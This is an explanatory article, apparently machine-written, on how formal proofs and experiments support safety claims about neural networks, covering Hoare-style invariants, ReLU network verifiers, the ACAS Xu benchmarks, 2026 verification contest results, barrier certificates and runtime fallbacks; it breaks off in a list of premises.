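# Proof and experiment as evidence that a neural network is safe

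## Safety claims and the two ways of supporting them

People use two main methods to try to show that a neural network is safe to use. One is to state exactly, in mathematical terms, what the network must or must not do, and then prove that it meets those requirements. The other, which is closer to biology, is to run the network in many situations, record what happens inside it, and switch parts of it off to see what changes. A proof gives certainty, but only about requirements that someone has managed to express mathematically. Experiments can test behaviour that nobody knows how to express that way, but their conclusions are less certain.

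### Neural networks and ordinary software

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns input numbers (the pixels of a photograph, the readings of an aircraft's sensors, a sentence encoded as numbers) into output numbers. The results also depend on another set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, can have trillions of them. Researchers don't choose the weights by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, they usually start with random weights and have the model predict the next word of a text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. The model repeats the task trillions of times. This process is called training, and once it starts, researchers have little control over the details.

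Ordinary software differs from a neural network because a person wrote each line for a reason, and a reviewer can ask what that reason was. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power rely on this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional pattern, in which engineers design a system to a precise specification and search systematically for hazards. They then split the overall safety claim into smaller claims about components, which they support with design checks, test results and sometimes formal proofs. The argument then stays mostly the same until the next design change.

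Little of this applies to a large trained network. Its developers choose a training objective and data, and find out afterwards what the network can do. A reviewer can inspect every weight but has no design document to check them against. The network's behaviour may also change with the wording of a request or with further training. Lee and colleagues also point out that a company that builds its product on somebody else's model may find that the supplier has changed the model since the safety checks.

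### What a safety claim contains

"The network is safe" is too vague to prove or to test. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard on the vocabulary of assurance, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that the value of an unambiguously defined property stays within limits, with limited uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions.

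It is useful to divide a safety claim about a neural network into four parts: the property, the conditions, the strength of the claim and its assumptions. The standard places assumptions in the argument that connects the evidence to the claim, but safety claims about networks depend so heavily on assumptions that these are better stated in the claim itself.

Suppose a network takes the relative position and speed of the closest aircraft and advises a pilot to climb, descend or hold level. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which are roughly of this kind, have become a standard test for proof methods. The property might be that the network does not advise a climb, and the conditions might be that another aircraft is less than 300 metres overhead. The assumptions would include accurate position reports from the sensors and a cockpit display that shows the network's actual advice.

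The remaining part of the claim, its strength, causes most of the confusion. Write f for the network and S for the set of all inputs that meet the conditions. The most demanding version of the claim is that for every x in S, f(x) is not "climb". A single counterexample refutes it. S contains far too many inputs to try one by one, so in practice only a mathematical argument about the whole set can establish the claim. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists such worst-case guarantees among the strongest available, but notes that the methods scale badly to large networks and need assumptions about the environment. Some participants worried that exaggerated worst cases could produce systems so cautious that they become less safe. For example, a network advising the pilot could satisfy the claim by always answering "hold level", even when the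 pilot needs to descend.

A weaker claim limits the failure rate. It says that if encounters in S follow some probability distribution D, the chance that f(x) is "climb" is less than p. This is far more feasible for a complicated system, but it explicitly allows failures. If p is one in a million, ten million such encounters could still produce nearly ten wrong climbs on average. The claim also applies only to D, so an airline that estimated the rate from flights over open ocean can't assume the same rate at a crowded airport. This kind of difference between the inputs people tested and the inputs the system later meets is called distribution shift, and the workshop report describes statistical methods as brittle when it occurs.

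Another claim is that the network's outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) were acceptable advice in the n cases tested. This leaves little to dispute except whether the testers judged the outputs correctly, but it is almost never the claim that anyone wants. A pilot cares about tomorrow's encounter, which was not among the tests. Applying the test results to that encounter requires an assumption about how the tested cases resemble the untested ones.

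A mechanism claim is about why the network behaves as it does. For example, the claim might be that the network does not advise a climb because a particular group of its components calculates the height difference and lowers the score for "climb" when the other aircraft is close above. If that is right, it is a reason to expect good advice on untested inputs. It also requires new assumptions, for instance that no other route through the network leads to "climb" and that the components keep doing the same job in unfamiliar conditions.

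If the every-input claim is true, the failure rate is zero for any distribution within S, and the network passes every test drawn from S. The reverse does not hold unless the tests cover every input in S. A mechanism claim is a different kind of claim, and it implies the every-input claim only if the description of the mechanism is complete and exact enough to serve as a proof.

### Proving a program correct

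A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the steps. In *How can we reason about software?*, Leroy (2021) traces the idea through papers by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and C. A. R. Hoare (1969). Hoare's paper, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote claims about programs in the form P {Q} R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes.

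One of Hoare's example programs divides x by y through repeated subtraction, giving a quotient q and a remainder r. All four numbers are non-negative integers.

```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

The specification is that at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. To prove it, one looks for an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q, which a reader can check by hand.

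At the start, r equals x and q is 0, so the invariant is x = x + y × 0, which is true. If the invariant holds before a pass through the loop, it also holds afterward. The pass replaces r with r − y and q with 1 + q, so the right-hand side becomes (r − y) + y × (1 + q), which simplifies to r + y × q, the same as before. The loop's condition, y ≤ r, guarantees that the subtraction never goes below zero. The loop stops only when that condition is false, meaning r is smaller than y, so both halves of the specification hold when it stops.

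With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while q goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and the final values satisfy 17 = 2 + 5 × 3. The proof does not depend on this run, because it covers every x and y.

Hoare pointed out that a theorem in this notation describes the result only "provided that the program successfully terminates". If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 forever and the user never gets an answer, but the theorem is still true. Hoare also noted that the property he had proved was necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and that any such proof applies only to a machine whose arithmetic obeys the axioms. Real machines differ, for example, in what they do when a sum exceeds the largest number they can store. So even when a three-line program has a correct proof, someone still has to ask whether the specification captured what people wanted and whether the assumptions hold.

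### Why trying cases is not enough

Hoare contrasted proof with the way programmers usually convince themselves, which is to try a program on a reasonable variety of examples and, once these work, come to believe that it will always work. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) illustrated the problem with a machine his university had bought, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. This was the basis for his much-repeated remark that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs but "never to show ...". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies this slightly, since testing every input is a proof when the set of inputs is finite and small enough.

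Dijkstra also worried about the size of programs. If a program has N components, each correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is roughly p^N. With a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, that probability is only about 37 per cent.

Dijkstra's answer was to use the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. A companion paper, *Structured programming*, concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. It also proposed that programmers restrict themselves to structures that make proofs manageable. This advice cannot be applied to a trained network, because although its internals can be inspected, no one arranged them to suit a proof or a reader.

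### Studying a network by experiment

Researchers run three basic kinds of experiment on networks. A test runs the network on a chosen input and compares the output with what the tester wanted. A measurement records values inside the network as it runs, for example to find out whether the other aircraft's height can be read from them. An ablation disables part of the network to see how its behaviour changes.

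Measurements and ablations support different conclusions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on a lesson from neuroscience that a system can contain information it does not use. A successful measurement therefore does not show that the height reading affects the advice. An ablation can show that a component matters to the behaviour but still leave several possible explanations of what the component does.

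Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for the internal causes of a network's behaviour, relies heavily on measurement and ablation. Josh Batson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, called it "very much a biological type of analysis", in remarks that Futurism took from MIT Technology Review. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish natural sciences such as physics, which explain phenomena by hypothesis and experiment, from formal sciences such as algebra, which derive theorems from axioms. They argue that interpretability is a natural science whose objects are artificial and formal. A network is a mathematical function, and researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can alter any internal value precisely, as if a physicist knew all the particles and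 forces and could move single atoms at will. Yet they still cannot say how the network will behave in general and have to find out by experiment. They therefore start with the mathematics and use observations to make sense of it, whereas physicists start with observations and look for mathematics that fits them.

Both proof and experiment can be applied to a neural network. The network is a function with known weights, so a statement about all its outputs on a set of inputs is a mathematical statement that one can try to prove. Experiment also has something to discover, because training produced the weights without any human plan. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's label reflects the fact that interpretability researchers mostly seek understanding rather than theorems, but it does not rule out proving theorems about networks.

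Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish explanations that only give the same outputs as the network from those that also match its internal steps. This matters for mechanism claims because a network can work quite differently from an explanation that matches its outputs, so its outputs might differ from the explanation's on the next input. They add that every explanation has some level of precision, and that a guarantee about a critical system requires more precision than monitoring or steering one. They discuss only the model itself. A deployed product may combine the model with search procedures, tools or other models, in which case a theorem or explanation about the model isn't enough to establish what the whole system will do.

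The choice between proof and experiment often depends on whether anyone can write the specification. Height, distance and speed are already numbers, so "no climb when the other aircraft is less than 300 metres above" translates directly into inequalities, but "does not mislead the user" has no such translation. The workshop report notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they have no analytical form. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement, because functions that carry meaning are hard to describe mathematically. The problem therefore affects both methods. Without a definition of misleading advice, there is no theorem to prove, and an experimenter looking for it has to rely on people to recognise it.

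## Proving that a network meets a specification

Once a specification is written as inequalities, whether a network meets it is a mathematical question. Programs called verifiers try to answer it using only the network's weights and the specification, so verification doesn't require explaining why training produced those weights.

### The verification problem

Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a property P of outputs, the verification problem is to decide whether f(x) satisfies P for every x in X. Usually X is a box, meaning each input number lies between a lower and an upper limit, and P is a few linear inequalities. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem in terms of unsafe outputs, so the verifier has to show that no input in X leads to an output in an unsafe set. A single input that does is a counterexample, which proves that the network does not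 meet the specification.

Most of the work concerns simple networks. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a function that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and then applies an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without activation functions, the whole network would be one linear function, which standard methods could verify easily. Each ReLU can add a bend to the function, and these bends make verification hard.

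A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. A safety argument requires soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. SobolBox, a tool entered in an annual verification contest, is really a thorough tester. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. In the contest report (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), the developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

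### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

The property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. (The true maximum is 1, as a sketch of the graph would show, but a verifier has no sketch to look at.)

Bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works out limits for each quantity in turn, from the input forward. Since x lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(x). Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), so it is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct, but the proof fails because the upper limit, 2, is more than 1.5.

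The failure comes from treating ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) as separate intervals, which ignores that both depend on the same x. It is not evidence against the network. An output of 2 would need ReLU(x) = 2 and ReLU(x − 1) = 0 at the same time, and no x does both, because the first requires x = 2 and the second requires x to be 1 or less.

One remedy is to split the problem at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on, so that the network is linear on each piece. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is off and y = x, which is at most 1. For x between 1 and 2, both ReLUs are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The two pieces cover every input, so this proves that y never exceeds 1.

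This result depended on keeping y as an expression in x. Plain intervals on the piece from 1 to 2 still give an upper limit of 2. Halving that piece lowers the limit to 1.5 on each half, which is just enough. A piece of width w in this region gives a limit of 1 + w, so proving that y is at most 1.1 would take ten pieces there. No amount of splitting would prove the exact bound of 1.

Modern tools therefore carry linear expressions forward instead of bare intervals. For any slope α between 0 and 1, the line αz never rises above ReLU(z), so substituting it for the second ReLU gives y ≤ x − α(x − 1). The upper bound on y is 2 again with α = 0, 1.5 with α = ½, and 1 with α = 1. This method needs only one pass and no splitting, but it proves the property only if the slope is well chosen. In larger networks, usually no single choice works everywhere, and the errors build up from layer to layer.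 *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes the same limitation for zonotopes, another way of representing sets of values that preserves linear relationships. Zonotopes represent a ReLU exactly if its input stays on one side of zero throughout the set, and only approximately if the input can cross zero.

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole of X and stops if they prove P. Otherwise, it splits the problem, either by dividing the input range or by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for one ReLU, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It continues until it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one. With n ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, and the network is linear in each, so in exact arithmetic the search must end. For 300 ReLUs, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the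 method is practical only if good bounds eliminate nearly all of those cases without the verifier having to check each one.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Neural network verification became known through its application to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns rather than climbs. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, which are clear of conflict (no turn needed) and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The previous advice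 and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted that engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out faults between the tested points. Their verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others as on or off. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three and Reluplex solved all eight.

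"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" then reports attempts to prove ten properties that somebody might want. Two of them state that the network never answers "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both on all 42 networks tested. Another states that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, at an average of more than two and a half hours each, and ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on a property about strong turns at large vertical separation.

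Reluplex also found counterexamples. One network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither. The network disagreed with the original table on that input, which confirmed a discrepancy also seen in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

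Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. This time the developers decided that the networks were fine, because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and that was acceptable even with no danger nearby. A counterexample therefore shows only that the network and the specification do not match, and a person still has to decide which of them to change.

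Proving ten properties is also much less than proving that the network gives the right advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs cover selected properties, whereas aviation needs the network to agree with the table everywhere. The paper describes an earlier project that came closer to this, for a reduced version of the system. The project divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network and table agreed in each one. Wherever the check failed, the aircraft would use stored entries from the table instead of the network. This is a sensible way to use a verifier that sometimes fails to reach a result, because each unproved box takes a little more memory but does not make the system less safe.

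### Where the tools stand in 2026

VNN-COMP, the contest in which SobolBox took part, gives every tool the same networks, specifications and time limits. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 contest settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, each within a time limit of less than two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. It combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds whose slopes it tunes automatically, and runs on graphics processors.

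Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and then propagates linear bounds without branching, produced 544 proofs. Comparing that with α,β-CROWN's 1,982 gives some idea of how much more sophisticated techniques help, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

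The overall percentage hides large differences between kinds of network. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
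| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for VGG-16, though some of those properties allowed only one pixel to change. Even small transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The percentages also depend on which properties are tested, and the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out images that a basic method could already verify.

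On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the overall winner. This may be a real advance, but the contest has no good way to check. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which they could find one. A false proof would probably go unnoticed, as the designers themselves warn. Elsewhere in the contest, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. To catch false proofs, the organisers now include problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN's only penalty came on these. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

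### How far proofs reach into language models

The sentence-classifier benchmark is the closest the main track comes to language. Its designers took sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human, or ask for medical advice, and generated rewordings with the same meaning. An existing language model turned each version into a list of numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around each sentence's versions. The task is to determine whether a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the same answer throughout the box. A proof that it does would not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence.

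*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention scores in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. These scores determine how much each word draws on the others, and the bounds hold for small changes around particular inputs. The experiments cover the first two of GPT-2's twelve layers, with five sample inputs and 480 score calculations for each setting. This is real progress in scale, but a bound on attention scores in an early layer is far from a guarantee about what the model will write. Today's largest models are also thousands of times bigger than GPT-2.

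Proving something about every possible text looks harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run the model on chosen inputs and look at the outputs. If the model's vocabulary has k tokens (words or pieces of words) and texts can be up to n tokens long, there are roughly kⁿ texts, and in the worst case the verifier has to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of at most ten tokens, that is about 10⁴⁷ texts. A verifier that analyses the weights can in principle avoid trying every text, as the ReLU tools do, but it needs a set of inputs with some structure it can use, such as all texts that follow a given grammar. Someone would also still have to write the specification.

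### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a violation is NP-complete. Problems in NP have solutions that are quick to check, and this one qualifies because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

Their proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of its three parts, the network computes

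1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses. An input with an output of n exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that quickly answered every such question would also solve 3-SAT quickly. (A few more ReLUs force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1.)

This is a worst-case result. A benchmark in the 2026 contest consisted of 100 random formulas translated in much this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them. Even so, the worst-case result explains why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, which means they sometimes return "unknown".

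Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis gave a reason to think that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT does, and translating 3-SAT into a verification problem needs only about one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so verification time would have had to grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. That argument no longer holds, because OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

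An algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential does not necessarily make network verification practical. Verification is still NP-complete, and it is still unknown whether any NP-complete problem has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size (the P versus NP question). Running times below every exponential can also be too long in practice. For example, 2 to the power √n grows more slowly than any exponential, but for n = 10,000 it is already about 10³⁰. Translating a network into a formula may also make the problem so much larger that a faster 3-SAT method does not give a faster verifier.

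### Networks that control physical systems

Each ACAS Xu property is about a single piece of advice. None of them guarantees that an aircraft following the advice, second after second, will avoid a collision. A proof of that has to include how the system moves, and it needs an invariant, as the proof of Hoare's division program did.

Suppose a drone tries to hover over a mark. Let x be its position in metres along a line, with the mark at 0, and suppose that each second the controller halves its distance from the mark, so the next position is x/2. The drone starts within 1 metre of the mark, and there are walls 2 metres away on both sides. A barrier certificate is a function B of the position that meets three conditions:

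- B(x) ≤ 0 at every possible starting position.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe position.
- If B(x) ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 at the next step.

Together they guarantee that the drone never reaches an unsafe position, however long it flies, because B starts at or below zero and no step can raise it above zero. Here B(x) = |x| − 1 works because it is at most 0 wherever the drone can start, it is positive at the walls, and halving a distance of 1 metre or less keeps it within 1 metre.

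If wind can push the drone up to 0.4 metres each second, a drone that starts 1 metre away may end up 0.9 metres away, and the certificate still holds. With gusts of 0.6 metres it may reach 1.1 metres, and the third condition fails. The drone is still safe, as a different certificate, |x| − 1.2, shows (from 1.2 metres away, it ends up at most 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 metres away). The failure of one certificate therefore doesn't prove that the drone is unsafe. With gusts of 1.2 metres, however, the drone can eventually hit a wall, so no certificate exists. The theorem guarantees safety only if the wind stays within the estimated limit.

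A barrier certificate shows that the system never enters an unsafe state. To show that the system converges to its target, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy draining away. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step from any other position in the region of interest. The region must have the form V(x) < c, so that a system that starts inside it cannot leave while V is falling. In still air, V(x) = x² works for the drone because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value.

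When the controller is a neural network, nobody can check these conditions by inspection, and often nobody can guess B or V either. Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as the certificate, join it to the controller and a model of the system's motion, and give the combined network to a verifier. The 2026 contest included 12 such problems with barrier-type certificates, where the conditions had to hold over a whole bounded range of states. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved six and found counterexamples for the other six. The systems are small, with two to six numbers describing the state. In the drone-stability benchmark, the model of the drone's motion is itself a small network, which Ladner and colleagues describe as trained to approximate the real dynamics. The proofs apply to that approximation, and a real drone may move differently.

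### Robustness as a specification

Image classifiers have no specification equivalent to "never say clear of conflict when an aircraft is directly ahead". Bollig remarks that it is extremely difficult to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Researchers mostly prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an image x, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most δ.

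This specification is precise, and it covers an enormous set of images. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, letting each value move by at most one step in either direction allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ different images. No testing programme could check more than a tiny fraction of them. Robustness is also worth having, because classifiers sometimes change their answer after alterations that no person would notice.

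The definition of local robustness does not include the correct label, so a network that calls every picture a cat is locally robust at every image and for every radius. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness at that photograph guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all nearby images. The proof shows that the label is constant, but checking whether it is correct depends on whoever labelled the original photograph.

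Researchers deal with this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and provably labels robustly. One classifier in the 2026 contest labelled 57 per cent of its test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35 per cent for changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each pixel value. This number is more useful, but the proof covers only the neighbourhood of each test image, and the claim that new images will be like the test images rests on sampling. A new photograph of the same stop sign, taken from a metre to the left, will almost certainly lie outside every verified neighbourhood.

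Some benchmarks are meant to model real-world changes. One covers a camera moving through a room, but only by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the task is to prove that the classifier labels all of them correctly. This is closer to what people care about, but the guarantee covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce. Randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, works on larger networks because it allows a small probability of error.

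### What a successful proof establishes

If a sound verifier reports success on one of the ACAS Xu properties about an aircraft directly ahead, we can conclude that the function defined by these particular weights never gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, for any combination of distance, angles and speeds within the stated ranges. This conclusion assumes that no error in the verifier affected the result and that the verifier's arithmetic matches the network's closely enough. The second assumption does not always hold in practice.

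The claim holds under any distribution shift that keeps the inputs inside those ranges. It does not cover an input just outside them, or a property that nobody thought to state, such as whether the turn the network recommends instead is in the right direction.

The proof also covers only one set of weights. If the engineers retrained the network that gave the inconsistent "weak left" advice, they would get a different function and have to rerun every proof about the network.

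## Proving the software around a network, and what every proof assumes

Even when a network is too large to verify, engineers can often prove properties of the ordinary software around it, which reads the sensors, passes the readings to the network and acts on the result. If that software checks each output before acting on it, a proof can guarantee some properties of the whole system, whatever the network does.

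### A fallback that overrides the network

The drone in the earlier example hovers over a mark, with walls 2 metres away on both sides and gusts that push it up to 0.6 metres each second. Suppose a large, unverified network now flies it, because the network uses less battery power than the old controller. Each second the network outputs a move u, and a few lines of code compute x + u, where the drone would end up in still air. If that position is within 0.6 metres of the mark, the code carries out the move. Otherwise it uses the old controller, which halves the distance to the mark.

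The invariant is that the drone is within 1.2 metres of the mark. It holds at the start, because the drone starts within 1 metre. If the code accepts the network's move, the move leaves the drone at most 0.6 metres from the mark, and wind pushes it at most 0.6 metres further. If the code rejects the move, the old controller takes over, and the certificate |x| − 1.2 already showed that it keeps the drone within 1.2 metres. The drone therefore never reaches a wall. Since u could be any number, the proof holds for every network, including one that somebody has retrained or tampered with.

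The guarantee covers only safety. If the network always chose moves that would hit the wall, the old controller would stay in charge, and the drone would be safe but save no power. The invariant also determines how much freedom the network has. If the invariant used 1.9 metres instead of 1.2, the code could accept any move that ends within 1.3 metres of the mark in still air, and the proof would still work.

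This method needs a fallback that is always safe and a check that a short program can perform. A chatbot can easily fall back on declining to answer, but nobody knows how to write a short program that recognises a misleading answer.

### Safety Nets

In a collision-avoidance system, the fallback can be the original table of advice. The project that divided the ACAS Xu inputs into 304,000 boxes used this fallback, and engineers call the combination of network and stored table entries a Safety Net. In August 2026 Christensen and colleagues used a five-step method to build simpler Safety Nets for two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. One system advises turns, and the other advises climbs and descents.

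1. Start from a table that gives the correct advice at every point of a grid. For each network in the turning system, the grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, which makes 53,792 points.
2. Train a network on the whole table. There is no need to hold back data for testing, because the aim is to memorise a known function.
3. Run the trained network at every grid point and compare its advice with the table's.
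4. Store each point where they differ, together with the correct advice, in a small lookup table.
5. In flight, look for the current input in the small table first. If it is there, give the stored advice, and otherwise ask the network.

The third step tests every input on the grid, so it is also a proof. The two systems use 49 networks with about 39 million grid points in total, which a computer can easily test. In the best designs, the networks gave the right advice at 97 per cent or more of the points. The finished system for turns was almost a thousand times smaller than the full table, and the one for climbs and descents was more than ten times smaller. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a larger lookup table.

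The guarantee applies only at the grid points. Neighbouring bearings are 9 degrees apart and neighbouring distances about 1,800 feet apart on average, so a real aircraft is almost always between grid points. The earlier project's verifiers covered the gaps by proving agreement over continuous regions, though only for one pair of speeds. If the software rounded every reading to the nearest grid point, its advice would always match the table's, but someone would then have to show that the right advice for the rounded position is also right for the real one. Christensen and colleagues write that testing every possible scenario ensures accurate outputs in real-world use, but a check of grid points is not enough to support that claim.

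### Proving that libraries do not crash

The software around a network usually includes third-party libraries, for example to decompress files or decode images. A bug in one can let an attacker use a malicious file to take control of the machine, then bypass both the network and the fallback. Proving that a library has no such bugs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a verification start-up, that used the language model Claude to write the proofs.

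The work started from a large collection of existing fuzz tests. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, through entry points that accept any string of bytes and pass it to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

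Claude proved the theorem for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The work took a few weeks, and every proof passed the kernel (the small core that checks each step) of a program called Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or more than 30 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

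The theorems assume that each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and under a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. They do not cover problems caused by linking to libraries at run time or by faulty hardware. They rule out only crashes and similar faults, so an image decoder that turned every photograph upside down would still satisfy its theorem, and a classifier that relied on it would receive upside-down images of traffic signs.

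### From "proved" to "safe"

Anyone who concludes from a proof that a system will not cause some harm relies on four premises:

1. The specification captures the harm, so a system that meets it will not cause the harm.
2. The model of the environment is accurate.
3. The program or network in the proof is the one that is running.
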